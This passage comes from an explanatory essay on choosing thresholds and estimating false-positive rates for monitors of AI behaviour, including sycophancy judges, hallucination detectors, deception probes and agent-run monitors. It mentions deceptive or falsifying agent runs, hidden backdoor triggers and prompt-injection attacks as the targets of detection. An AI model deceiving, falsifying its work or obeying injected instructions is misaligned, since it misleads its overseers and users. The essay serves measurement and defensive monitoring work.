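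Costs give a more complete answer, for anyone willing to put numbers on them. Let *c*F be the cost of a false flag and *c*M the cost of a miss. Let *f*₁(*s*) be how common the score *s* is among outputs with the behaviour and *f*₀(*s*) how common it is among clean outputs. At a given score, not flagging has an expected cost proportional to *c*M × *p* × *f*₁(*s*), and flagging has one proportional to *c*F × (1 − *p*) × *f*₀(*s*). Flagging is therefore cheaper when

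*f*₁(*s*) / *f*₀(*s*) > (*c*F / *c*M) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the score points to the behaviour. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false flag, the ratio must exceed about 1 to justify a flag at a base rate of 5%, about 5 at 1%, and about 50 at 0.1%. A single threshold on the score implements the rule only if the ratio rises with the score.

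The invented sycophancy detector from earlier had a recall of 60%, 80% and 94% at thresholds of 90, 70 and 50, with false-positive rates of 0.5%, 2% and 10%. If a miss again costs 20 times as much as a false flag, the total cost per 1,000 responses, counted in false flags, is as follows:

| Base rate | Flag above 90 | Flag above 70 | Flag above 50 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 405 | 219 | **155** |
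| 1% | 85 | **60** | 111 |
| 0.1% | **13** | 24 | 101 |

The best threshold rises from 50 to 90 as the behaviour becomes rarer, even though the detector and the costs stay the same. The operator often knows the base rate only roughly, but can still use the table to check whether the choice of threshold is sensitive to it, as it is here.

### False flags in training data

The harm from a false flag depends on what the operator does with flagged outputs. One use of flags is in labelling training data. Cundy and Gleave proposed a scheme in which a probe screens the responses that a model will learn from. Cheap labellers, who can't spot a good lie, grade the responses that the probe doesn't flag, and expensive labellers grade those it does, so a false flag wastes an expensive review.

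*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) also tests a cheaper variant that skips the review and penalises every response the probe flags. Normally, a truthful response gets a reward of 1, a flagged lie −1 and an unflagged lie 2. Under the variant, a truthful response also gets −1 if the probe wrongly flags it. A simulated labeller prefers the truthful response to the lie with probability exp(*R*t) / (exp(*R*t) + exp(*R*d)), where *R*t and *R*d are the rewards for the truthful response and the lie. If the lie is flagged, the labeller prefers the truthful response 88% of the time, but only 50% if that response is flagged too. If the lie is not flagged, a false flag on the truthful response lowers the probability from 27% to 5%.

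False flags therefore teach the model that some truthful answers are as bad as lies. Even so, the variant produced models about as honest as the full scheme did, and Hollinsworth and colleagues saw no deterioration even with a probe that flagged up to roughly half of the truthful responses. False flags may do more harm in real training. Every comparison in the study's data pairs a truthful response with a deceptive one, whereas ordinary preference data includes many comparisons between two truthful responses. In those comparisons, a false flag would push the model towards the unflagged response even if it were less helpful.

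### Thresholds that maximise F1 or accuracy

Many papers use the threshold that gives the highest accuracy or F1 score on a test set. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct flags, false flags and misses. It is convenient because it can be used without stating how bad a false flag is compared with a miss. But the number of false flags depends on how many clean outputs are in the test set, so the threshold that maximises F1 does too.

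For the invented detector, the threshold with the highest F1 depends on how much of the test set is sycophantic. When half of it is, F1 is highest at a threshold of 50 (0.92, against 0.75 at a threshold of 90). At 5%, the best of the three thresholds is 70, with an F1 of 0.73, and at 1% it is 90, with an F1 of 0.57. Accuracy is highest at 50 on the balanced set and at 90 on the other two. A researcher who tunes the detector on a balanced benchmark and then deploys it where 1% of responses are sycophantic would flag 10% of clean responses, without anyone having deliberately chosen that rate. The cost rule also depends on the base rate, but it requires the operator to state what that rate is.

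*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) shows the effect with real detectors. Cherif ran six hallucination detectors on 600 answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). The models hallucinated in 93% of their answers to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but in only 2.5% of their answers to ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Thresholds tuned for F1 on TruthfulQA gave an average F1 of 0.85 there and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge.

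The F1 of 0.85 on TruthfulQA is lower than the 0.96 a detector would get by flagging every answer, because 186 of the 200 answers were hallucinations. On ARC-Challenge, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.05, almost the same as the 0.06 from the tuned thresholds. The 0.06 is imprecise because the ARC-Challenge set had only five hallucinations. This doesn't affect the general lesson that a detector can get a high F1 by flagging nearly everything when most of the test set shows the behaviour.

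### Fixing recall and accepting the false positives

An operator who cares most about misses can instead fix recall and measure the resulting false-positive rate. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) did this for systems that answer from retrieved documents, where a hallucination is a response that the documents don't support. It applied the conformal rule to known hallucinations instead of clean outputs. It set the threshold near the 5th percentile of their scores, so that a new hallucination would score above it about 95% of the time.

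The detector averaged three scores. One used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to measure how far the response was from the documents. Another came from a model that judges whether one text entails another, and the third counted words in the response with no close match in the documents. On four benchmarks, the results were:

| Benchmark | Where the hallucinations came from | Recall | False-positive rate |
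|---|---|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The thresholds met the recall target almost exactly on every benchmark, but the false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how well the scores separated hallucinated from faithful answers. On Natural Questions, swapped answers averaged 0.49 and faithful ones 0.11, so a threshold of 0.47 separated them. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 and 0.30, so catching 95% of the hallucinations required a threshold of 0.06, far below the score of a typical faithful answer. Lowering the recall target to 80% only reduced the false-positive rate to 90%.

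WikiBio also shows that high accuracy can hide a high false-positive rate. The detector was 91.6% accurate despite flagging half of the faithful texts, because 92% of the texts contained hallucinations. Flagging every text would have been slightly more accurate. The 50% false-positive rate is a rough estimate, since only about 19 of the 238 texts were faithful.

Sinha concludes that similarity between a response and its sources can't expose a plausible falsehood. The results support this for the scores tested, but more strongly for some than for others. An ensemble of two entailment models had a false-positive rate of 57% on HaluEval at 93% recall, which is very high but well below 100%. A recall guarantee isn't enough for choosing a threshold, because a detector that flags everything can also satisfy it.

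### Judges without a usable scale

All of these procedures need a score that can take many values, and an LLM judge may not provide one. Sinha also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge HaluEval answers, and it flagged 7% of the faithful ones and 67% of the hallucinations. At the same recall, the embedding-based detector's false-positive rate would have been about 78%. But the judge returned only a verdict, so an operator who needed a false-positive rate of 1% had no threshold to raise.

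The operator can shift the judge's false-positive rate by rewording its prompt, but only by trial and error, and must measure the rate again for each wording. The operator can also ask the judge several times and count the votes. Zhang and colleagues' judge, for example, gives a positive label when at least two of its three votes are positive. Requiring all three would be stricter and requiring only one looser, so the vote count acts as a score with four values. Repeated votes are of limited help because a model that misreads a transcript once will often misread it the same way again.

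Asking judges for a score from 1 to 100 may still not allow a threshold with the intended false-positive rate, because judges often favour a few round numbers and give many outputs the same score. Suppose that of 1,000 clean outputs, 983 score below 90, 14 score exactly 90 and 3 score 95. Flagging scores above 90 gives a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and flagging scores of 90 or more gives 1.7%, so no threshold gives 1%.

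The safe choice is to flag only scores strictly above 90, which satisfies both the conformal and the Neyman-Pearson rule in this example but probably lowers recall somewhat. The operator could also flag a random half of the outputs that score exactly 90, which brings the average false-positive rate to 1%, but then two identical outputs could get different verdicts. A better tie-breaker is a second informative score, such as the average of several ratings.

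### Why a score of 0.8 need not mean 80%

A hallucination detector's score can be treated as a probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8, for example, really are hallucinated. Operators sometimes treat the score as a probability and pick a threshold that seems cautious, such as 0.8, instead of using clean outputs to choose one.

Most of Cherif's detectors were poorly calibrated. The study measured expected calibration error, which groups outputs by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and the share of its outputs that are hallucinated. Semantic entropy had an error of 0.08, and the other five detectors had errors between 0.37 and 0.51. The detector based on an entailment model scored 74% of all answers between 0.9 and 1.0, whether or not they were hallucinated. A self-consistency detector, which compares five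 sampled answers, gave some answers scores that were too low. Among answers that it scored between 0.05 and 0.20, between 39% and 69% were hallucinated.

These errors are unsurprising given how the detectors calculate their scores. In one of them, the model rates its confidence in each of its claims from 1 to 10, and the detector divides the average rating by ten and subtracts the result from one. The score is therefore between 0 and 1, but the calculation does not make it a probability.

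A well-calibrated detector can also fail to separate hallucinated answers from correct ones. Semantic entropy had the lowest calibration error in Cherif's comparison, but its AUROC was only 0.53, hardly better than chance. Since 56.5% of the answers in this dataset were hallucinated, a detector that gave every answer a score of 0.565 would have been perfectly calibrated but unable to tell the two kinds apart. Semantic entropy also originally gave higher scores to correct answers, so Cherif had to reverse its scores, along with those of two other detectors. An operator who had set a high threshold on the original scores would have been more likely to flag correct answers than hallucinated ones.

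Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of hallucination in a dataset where 56.5% of answers are hallucinated. In a setting where only 2.5% are, the same score means a chance of about 7%, if the scores of hallucinated and correct answers are each distributed as before. A threshold set on clean scores keeps its false-positive rate under such a change, because that rate doesn't depend on the base rate.

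### The unit of decision

A false-positive rate of 1% is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a percentage of turns or of runs. Zhang and colleagues set their probes' thresholds per neutral turn but measured recall over whole runs, which average 16 turns. Besides the falsification probe, they tested a combined detector that raised a flag whenever a probe for falsification, concealment or equivocation crossed its threshold. Its AUROC was 0.943. It caught 17.9% of the deceptive runs when it flagged 1% of neutral turns, and 35.9% when it flagged 2%.

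Since a run counts as flagged if any of its turns does, an honest agent gets a new chance of a false flag on every turn. If the turns were independent, the share of clean runs with at least one false flag would be 1 − (1 − *F*)^*m*, where *m* is the number of turns:

| False positives per turn | 16 turns | 60 turns |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 15% | 45% |
| 2% | 28% | 70% |
| 5% | 56% | 95% |

Zhang and colleagues allowed runs of up to 60 turns. At a false-positive rate of 5% per turn, the falsification probe caught all the falsifying runs, but by this calculation it would also have flagged more than half of the clean runs of average length.

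Turns in the same run aren't independent. They share a task and a style, so a detector that wrongly flags one is more likely to flag the next. With a false-positive rate of 1% per turn, the share of 16-turn runs with at least one false flag can be anywhere from 1%, if the flags are all concentrated in the same runs, to 16%, if no run has more than one. Assuming independence gives about 15%, which is close to the worst case.

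Zhang and colleagues' probe results don't include a false-positive rate per run, but the AUROC limits how high it can be, assuming that the AUROC and recall come from the same run scores. The test had 37 runs with falsification and 295 clean runs, which makes 10,915 pairs of one falsifying run and one clean run. The falsification probe's AUROC of 0.979 means that it scored the clean run higher in about 230 of these pairs. At the 1% setting, the probe missed 30 of the 37 falsifying runs. Any clean run it flagged must have scored higher than all 30, which accounts for 30 of the wrongly ordered pairs. The probe can therefore have flagged at most 7 of the 295 clean runs, or 2.4%. At the 2% setting, the same reasoning gives at most 14, or just under 5%.

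These limits are far below the 15% and 28% in the table. Either the false flags were concentrated in a few runs, or the neutral turns used to set the threshold scored higher than the turns in the test runs. The rate per turn is not enough to tell which.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to set the threshold in the same unit as the decision. For an agent monitor that raises one alarm per run, the operator would take the highest score in each of 1,000 clean runs and apply one of the rules above to those maxima. The conformal threshold would be the 991st smallest of these. This method makes no assumption about how turns within a run are related, but the clean runs need to be about as long as the runs being monitored. If the agents later take on longer tasks, the false-positive rate per run will rise even if their behaviour on each turn stays the same.

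Setting a threshold per turn and assuming that turns are independent would be harder and less safe. To keep the false-positive rate at 1% over a run of 16 independent turns, the rate per turn would have to be 0.063%. The Neyman-Pearson rule would then need at least 4,770 clean turns, about as many as 299 runs of that length contain.

### Combining several scores

Running several detectors on one output can also raise the overall false-positive rate. If four hallucination scores each flag 1% of clean outputs, and a flag from any one is enough, together they can flag up to 4%. Limiting each score to 0.25% keeps the total within 1% but ignores the combined evidence when an output looks moderately suspicious on all four.

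Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use a procedure that takes account of such agreement. It begins by converting each score into a conformal *p*-value:

*p* = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high) / (1 + number of clean scores).

If 4 of 1,000 clean outputs score at least as high as the new one, *p* is 5/1,001, or about 0.5%. Flagging when a single *p*-value is at most 1% is the same as using the conformal threshold described earlier. Converting scores to *p*-values also makes scores on different scales comparable, since every *p*-value is based on rank among clean outputs.

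The procedure then sorts the *K* *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *j*th with

α / ((1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*)) × *j*/*K*.

The method flags the output if any *p*-value is at or below its cutoff. The sum of fractions allows for dependence between the scores, and ε is a small margin for error in the clean sample. With four scores, a 10% target and ε close to zero, the cutoffs are 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. One score in the top 1.2% of clean scores is enough for a flag, and so are four scores that are each in the top 4.8%.

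Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2023) developed the procedure in *Principled out-of-distribution detection via multiple testing* to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data. They proved that, with a large enough clean sample, the false-positive rate stays under α with a chosen probability, which is the same kind of guarantee the Neyman-Pearson rule gives. But Li and colleagues used 1,000 clean prompts in their main experiments, which they acknowledge is too few for a strong guarantee. They adjusted the cutoffs until the observed false-positive rate was 10%, so the experiments measure how well the combined detector separates the two groups but don't test whether the guarantee holds in practice. A 1% target would be harder still, because the first cutoff would be 0.12%, and only a score higher than those of all 1,000 clean prompts could meet it.

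The combined scores included semantic entropy, a variant of it, and two measures of how similar 20 sampled answers are. At a 10% false-positive rate, the combination had the highest recall in three of eight model-dataset pairs and came within about 4.5 percentage points of the best single score in the others. Its main advantage was that it never did badly, while some single scores did. On TriviaQA, a score based on shared wording detected between 30% and 57% of the hallucinations, depending on the model, while the combination detected between 82% and 91%. This is a good reason to combine scores when the operator doesn't know in advance which one will fail.

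These experiments classify prompts rather than individual answers. A prompt counted as clean if at least 18 of the model's 20 sampled answers shared enough wording with the reference answer. A prompt that the model answered correctly 17 times out of 20 counted as a hallucination, and flagging it counted as a success, even though a user would usually have received a correct answer. The 10% false-positive rate therefore applies only to prompts that the model almost always answers correctly, and the share of all correct answers that the detector flags could be considerably higher.

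## Estimating the false-positive rate and how far it carries over

A threshold chosen to flag 1% of a clean sample will flag 1% of that sample, so counting flags there only confirms that the threshold was calculated correctly. To estimate the false-positive rate on new outputs, the tester needs clean outputs that were not used to build the detector, which includes training a probe, setting its threshold and writing a judge's prompt.

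It is easy to forget that a judge's prompt can be fitted to the outputs used to test it. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark of social sycophancy, describes judge prompts that began with a definition from the literature and grew as the researchers added examples of what did and didn't count. A judge will probably get an output right if that output led to a change in its prompt, so the same output can't be used to estimate the judge's error rate.

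A fresh sample can also expose mistakes, such as the threshold error that Cooney and colleagues found in earlier probe work. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, although the probe flagged whole responses by their average score. Correcting the error lowered recall, so it must have raised the threshold, and the uncorrected probe was presumably flagging more than the intended 1% of ordinary responses. Running the finished probe on a second set of ordinary responses would have shown this.

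The fresh outputs shouldn't be near-copies of the old ones. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested AI tutors on 360 student misconceptions, each in nine variants that differed in how the student pressed for agreement and how confident the student sounded. They put all nine variants of each misconception in the same set, either development or test.

### Intervals

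*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) illustrates the procedure, although its detector identifies manipulated images rather than model behaviour. The researchers kept the detector unchanged, used 5,000 images to set a threshold with a 5% target, and measured the false-positive rate on another 5,000. The detector flagged 279 of these, or 5.58%, with a 95% interval of 4.98% to 6.25%. When they set the threshold on only 100 images, the rate averaged 5.25% over repeated draws, but one draw in twenty gave more than 8.3%.

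An interval gives the range of true rates compatible with the count. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval can be found by trying different rates. Suppose a detector flags 1 of 100 clean outputs. The upper limit is 5.4%, because a detector with that true rate would flag at most one of the 100 only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 0.025%, because a detector with that true rate would flag at least one only 2.5% of the time.

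The Wilson interval is an approximation that needs no trial and error. For *k* flags among *n* clean outputs, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z* √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²).

| Flagged | Measured rate | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 of 19 | 26% | 9% to 51% | 12% to 49% |
| 1 of 100 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
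| 0 of 300 | 0% | 0% to 1.2% | 0% to 1.3% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 100 of 10,000 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, while the Wilson interval does so about 95% of the time on average and is often a little narrower. Either is fine for most purposes. The usual formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unsuitable because it gives −1% to 3% for 1 false positive in 100 and an interval of zero width for 0 in 300.

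The top row shows the *PersistBench* sycophancy judge, which wrongly flagged 5 of 19 acceptable responses, as inferred from its published figures. Its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from 9%, which would be tolerable, to more than 50%.

### How many clean outputs a low rate needs

If a detector flags none of 300 clean outputs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. A detector with a true rate of *F* would flag none of them with probability (1 − *F*)^300, which falls to 5% when *F* is 1.0%. The table gives 1.2% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side. The rule of three approximates the one-sided upper limit as 3/*n* when a detector flags none of *n* clean outputs.

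The same calculation shows that claiming a rate below 0.1% requires at least 2,995 clean outputs, none of them flagged, which is the same minimum as for the Neyman-Pearson rule. One flag raises the minimum to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300.

These are minimum sizes, and a good detector can easily fail the test. If the true rate is 0.05%, half of what the tester wants to claim, the detector has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 clean outputs without a flag. To raise that chance to about 80%, the tester needs about 19,500 clean outputs and can allow up to 12 flags. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 100 false flags, and so about 100,000 clean outputs.

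Validation sets for judges are usually far smaller. *ELEPHANT* used three annotators to label 150 examples for each of its measures. If half of those examples were clean, a judge that flagged none of the 75 could still have a false-positive rate of almost 4%. That precision is enough for comparing models whose sycophancy rates differ by tens of percentage points, but not for monitoring traffic in which the behaviour is rare.

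### Several outputs per prompt

All of these figures assume independent outputs. Testers often sample several replies to each prompt, and a detector that wrongly flags one reply tends to flag the others. The usual adjustment divides the number of outputs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of replies per prompt. The correlation ρ is 0 if replies to the same prompt are no more likely to get the same verdict than replies to different prompts, and 1 if they always get the same verdict. With 10 replies to each of 100 prompts and a ρ of 0.3, the 1,000 outputs count as about 270 independent ones. If the detector flags ten of the 1,000, the interval is then about 0.3% to 3%, instead of 0.5% to 1.8%.

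In Kasneci and Kasneci's tutoring data, each combination of tutor and type of pressure has about 756 replies, three to each of 252 misconceptions. The published intervals, such as 17.9% ± 2.7 points, match those for 756 independent replies. If the correlation ρ among replies to the same misconception were 0.5, the margin would be about 3.9 points.

Resampling by prompt (a cluster bootstrap) accounts for the correlation automatically, so the tester doesn't have to guess ρ. The tester draws 100 prompts at random from the 100 in the sample, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw of a prompt includes all ten of its replies. The tester computes the false-positive rate, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

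Resampling is unreliable when false flags are very rare. If the detector flagged nothing, every resample also has a rate of zero. The tester can then count prompts instead. If none of 100 prompts produced a flag, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is about 3%, however many replies each prompt has.

### Hidden positives among the clean outputs

A few mislabelled outputs can dominate a low false-positive rate. Let *h* be the share of supposedly clean outputs that really show the behaviour. The detector flags those at its recall *R* and the rest at its true false-positive rate *F*, so

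measured rate = (1 − *h*)*F* + *hR*.

If 1% of the examples labelled clean are really positives, a detector with 84% recall and a true false-positive rate of 0.5% will have a measured rate of 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 84%, or about 1.3%. More than 60% of the apparent false positives would be correct flags, and higher recall would raise the measured rate further. The error stays below a tenth of the true rate only if no more than about one clean label in 1,700 is wrong. Human labelling of sycophancy or deception is usually much less accurate than that.

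Label errors in public datasets may be far more common than 1%. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the labels in one part of Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive replies. The model's labels differed from the dataset's for 13% of the replies marked as honest and 34% of those marked as lies. Some of these differences will be the model's mistakes. But if only a tenth of the differing replies marked as honest were lies, 1.3% of all replies marked as honest would be hidden positives.

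The easiest fix is to reread the flagged outputs. Hidden positives inflate the rate only when the detector flags them, so in the example about 13 outputs in every 1,000 would need rereading. Whoever rereads them shouldn't know which outputs the detector flagged, so it helps to mix in some unflagged ones.

Rereading doesn't help with the opposite mistake, where labellers mistake a near miss for the behaviour and so remove it from the clean set. Suppose they do this to 20 of 1,000 clean outputs, and the detector flags 10 of those 20 and 5 of the other 980. The measured false-positive rate is then about 0.5% (5 of 980), while the true rate is 1.5% (15 of 1,000).

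### Which outputs to label

Operators often review only flagged outputs, since somebody has to look at those anyway. This gives the detector's precision. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses, reviewers would find 19 of the 59 flags wrong, but they couldn't calculate the false-positive rate without also knowing how many clean responses went unflagged. They could still estimate it roughly if they knew the behaviour was rare, but not if it was common. If between 0 and 100 of the 1,000 responses were sycophantic, the 19 false flags would give a rate between 1.9% and 2.1%.

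Labelling some unflagged outputs as well solves the problem only if the calculation accounts for how they were chosen. Suppose the reviewers also read 59 of the 941 unflagged responses, chosen at random, and find 58 of them clean. Pooling the labels without weighting them gives 19 false flags among 77 clean responses, or 25%. But each unflagged response in the sample represents about 16, and weighting for this gives the correct rate of 2%. Medical statisticians call this error verification bias, which arises when a test result influences who gets the definitive check.

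A third habit is to run two judges and have people settle the cases on which they disagree. Kasneci and Kasneci used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 4,529 tutoring replies, which the same two models had written. GPT-5.2 flagged 120 replies as sycophantic and Claude flagged 634. The judges disagreed on 530 replies. Kasneci and Kasneci read all of those, plus a random 100 on which the judges agreed.

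Of the 530 disputed replies, 520 were found to be sycophantic and 10 acceptable. A reply was disputed if one judge flagged it and the other didn't, so each of the 10 acceptable replies was a false positive for exactly one judge. The two judges' false-positive rates on those 10 replies must therefore add up to 100%, as they would for any pair of judges, however good.

The sample of agreed cases allows a proper estimate. Of 98 usable replies that both judges had passed, Kasneci and Kasneci found 88 acceptable and 10 sycophantic. Pooling all 630 cases gives Claude a false-positive rate of up to 10%, because it flagged at most 10 of 98 acceptable replies. But the 88 were sampled from a much larger group. The published counts imply that both judges flagged about 112 replies and both passed about 3,890, assuming they disagreed only about whether a reply was sycophantic, not about how it was sycophantic.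 About 3,490 of those 3,890 would be acceptable, so Claude's false-positive rate is at most about 10 in 3,500, or 0.3%, provided the flags both judges agreed on were correct.

Recall is biased in the other direction. Claude flagged about 97% of the sycophantic replies among the 630. But the audit overturned 10 of 98 cases, and that rate would mean both judges missed about 400 sycophantic replies, which would lower Claude's recall to around 60%. The exact interval for 10 of 98 is 5% to 18%, so the number missed could be anywhere from 200 to 700. The study's headline sycophancy rate of 14.1% includes the ten that the audit found but not the rest, which would raise it to about 23%.

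A low false-positive rate means little without recall, as GPT-5.2's results as a detector show. It flagged none of the 2,263 replies from the GPT-5.2 tutor, so its false-positive rate on them was zero, but 322 of those replies were sycophantic according to the final labels. Leniency towards its own replies only partly explains this, because it also missed 200 of 210 replies by the Claude tutor that people had labelled as sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci did the human labelling themselves, and another pair of readers might disagree with them about which replies are tactful and which capitulate.

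*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that reason about images, uses a third judge when the first two disagree, which happened in 23.2% of single-turn cases and 19.8% of multi-turn ones. Its main comparison also holds on the cases where the first two agreed, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on the tiebreaker. However, errors that both judges share remain in the labels. In the tutoring study, about a tenth of the replies that both judges passed were passed wrongly.

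A random sample, stratified if necessary, avoids these problems. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three people labelled each of 300 responses, split evenly by model, scenario and whether the model had seen earlier conversations with the user. GPT-4o as judge agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time. The other 18.5% includes both false positives and misses, so the judge's false-positive rate could be well above or below that figure. It could be calculated from the same labels, as the share the judge flagged of the responses that the majority marked as clean.

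### A rate that rests on seven false flags

*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) used pattern matching to detect invented sums of money, such as "USD 1.3 billion", in summaries of financial text. The summaries came from an ordinary language model and versions of it fine-tuned on financial data. Two annotators checked a sample of the summaries, and the detector had a false-positive rate of 13.0% on those where they agreed.

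The detector flagged 7 of the 54 summaries that the annotators agreed were clean. That is a false-positive rate of about 13%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 5.4% to 24.9%, which is too wide to justify reporting the rate to a decimal place. In six of the seven, the ordinary model had correctly copied a figure from a company filing, and the detector's pattern matched the format of the amount ("$X million"). A better pattern might remove all six, leaving 1 false positive in 54, or 1.9%, with an interval of 0.05% to 9.9%.

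The false-positive rate also differed greatly between kinds of text. The checked sample included only 13 excerpts from real filings that contained figures, so the ordinary model wrote at most 13 summaries of such excerpts. The detector wrongly flagged six of them, a rate of at least 46%. Elsewhere it wrongly flagged one clean summary out of at least 41. On the full test set, it flagged only 15 of the ordinary model's 240 summaries, or 6.3%, and Li and Liu attribute most of those flags to the same formatting problem. The 13.0% average is therefore too high for that model on the full set and far too low for real filings that contain figures.

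The denominator is also uncertain. Li and Liu left out 8 summaries on which the annotators disagreed. If all 8 were clean, the false-positive rate would be between 11% and 24%, depending on how many the detector flagged. They also tested a detector for vaguer claims, such as "revenue increased", and reported a false-positive rate of 12.0% (9 of 75). They left out 40 disputed summaries in that test, so the corresponding range is 8% to 43%. The published counts also add up to only 150 summaries, although 50 inputs and four versions of the model should give 200.

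### Fixed thresholds on new data

Even a precise estimate of the false-positive rate may not hold for outputs unlike those in the clean sample. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) studies text-similarity guardrails for AI agents. Its threshold flagged none of the 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, Luna and Sol. On 192 new legitimate replies from each model, with different request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of Luna's (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

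Sampling error can't account for this, since zero flags among 192 puts the rate below about 1.5%. The templates and formats changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. An earlier test in the same study used the same templates for calibration and testing, and the threshold produced no false alerts but missed all 13 real problems. That test alone would have suggested that the false-positive rate would stay near zero. Recall was also poor on the new tasks, where the strict threshold cut the number of real problems caught in Luna's replies from 11 of 19 to 1.

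Much of the other evidence comes from detectors of attacks on a model rather than of the model's own behaviour, but the statistical problem is the same. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which deals with attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, uses the term "calibration transfer" for whether a threshold keeps its intended false-positive rate when the harmless traffic changes. Tidy instruction datasets differ a good deal from what people type into chatbots, so a threshold set on those datasets may give a quite different false-positive rate in real use.

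*SpecGuard* (2026) shows why a threshold set on one task can fail on another even when the detector still works. The detector looks for hidden triggers planted in a model by measuring how often the model accepts words that a smaller model proposes. Clean inputs have high acceptance rates on structured tasks such as maths and code, where few continuations are plausible, and lower, more variable rates on summarisation. Triggered inputs average well below all of these. On summarisation, the detector still separated clean from triggered inputs with an AUROC of 0.874, but a threshold that suited maths would flag many clean inputs.

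Resetting the threshold on the new data restores the false-positive rate but can make the detector miss almost everything it is meant to catch. An operator who checked only the false-positive rate would think such a detector was working. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports tests of detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. In two of the test sets, one detector scored harmless documents so high that keeping the false-positive rate at 1% required the highest possible threshold. At that threshold, it missed 98.3% of the attacks in one set and 99.3% in the other.

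Thresholds sometimes carry over. In *HalluProbe* (2026), a study of another detector of planted triggers, accuracy changed little when the threshold came from a different attack or a different underlying model. The suggested explanation, which is plausible, is that clean and tampered models score so differently that the exact threshold hardly matters. But the result is about accuracy, and a false-positive rate can double from 1% to 2% while accuracy barely changes.

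A deception probe's performance can vary widely between datasets. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a standard probe on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies from the same model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.984, on a game in which the model was told to lie, to 0.374, on questions where the model was pressured to deny facts it knew. An AUROC below 0.5 means that honest replies tended to score higher than deceptive ones, so on that dataset, averaged over all possible thresholds, the probe would flag honest replies more often than lies.

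Probes trained and tested on the same dataset did almost perfectly on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contain the information. But the signal the standard probe learns from its training data is not the same in every setting, much as Hopkins and colleagues found for different types of lie. Natarajan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such probes flagged fiction and role play, so an operator whose users write a lot of stories should measure the false-positive rate on stories.

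### Rates by stratum

One figure for all traffic is enough only while the mix stays the same. If the tester measures the rate separately for each kind of output, anyone can recompute the overall rate for a new mix by weighting the separate rates. In an invented example, the detector is worse on long replies, because it takes the highest score of any token and a long reply has more of them, and worse again outside English, because its training data was all English:

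| Clean outputs | False-positive rate | Share at launch | Share a year later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English, short | 0.4% | 70% | 45% |
| English, long | 1.5% | 20% | 15% |
| Other languages | 3.0% | 10% | 40% |
| Overall rate | | 0.9% | 1.6% |

The overall rate nearly doubles, although the detector is equally good or bad at each kind of output as before.

The right strata depend on the detector. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), people checked GPT-4o's verdicts in three scenarios. They agreed with 98% of its verdicts in debates, where the model's position is explicit, but 81% on questions with a false premise, where a model may correct the user gently. All the checked replies came from one model, DeepSeek-v3, so the check doesn't show how well GPT-4o judges replies from a model that hedges more. Outputs should therefore also be stratified by the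 model that wrote them.

Each stratum needs its own sample, but a small sample can show a high false-positive rate by chance. If a detector's true false-positive rate is 1% in every stratum and the tester takes 100 clean outputs from each of 20 strata, the chance that at least one stratum will show a rate of 4% or more is about 30%. A stratum with a surprising rate is worth sampling again before anyone acts on the result.

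### When the monitored model changes

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) shows a measured false-positive rate that rose when a new model came out. OpenAI tests how well a monitor, in this case GPT-5 Thinking, can identify what a model is doing from its chain of thought. It ran 13 evaluations, each with a grader that determines whether the behaviour really occurred. The card reports true-negative rates, which are one minus the false-positive rate.

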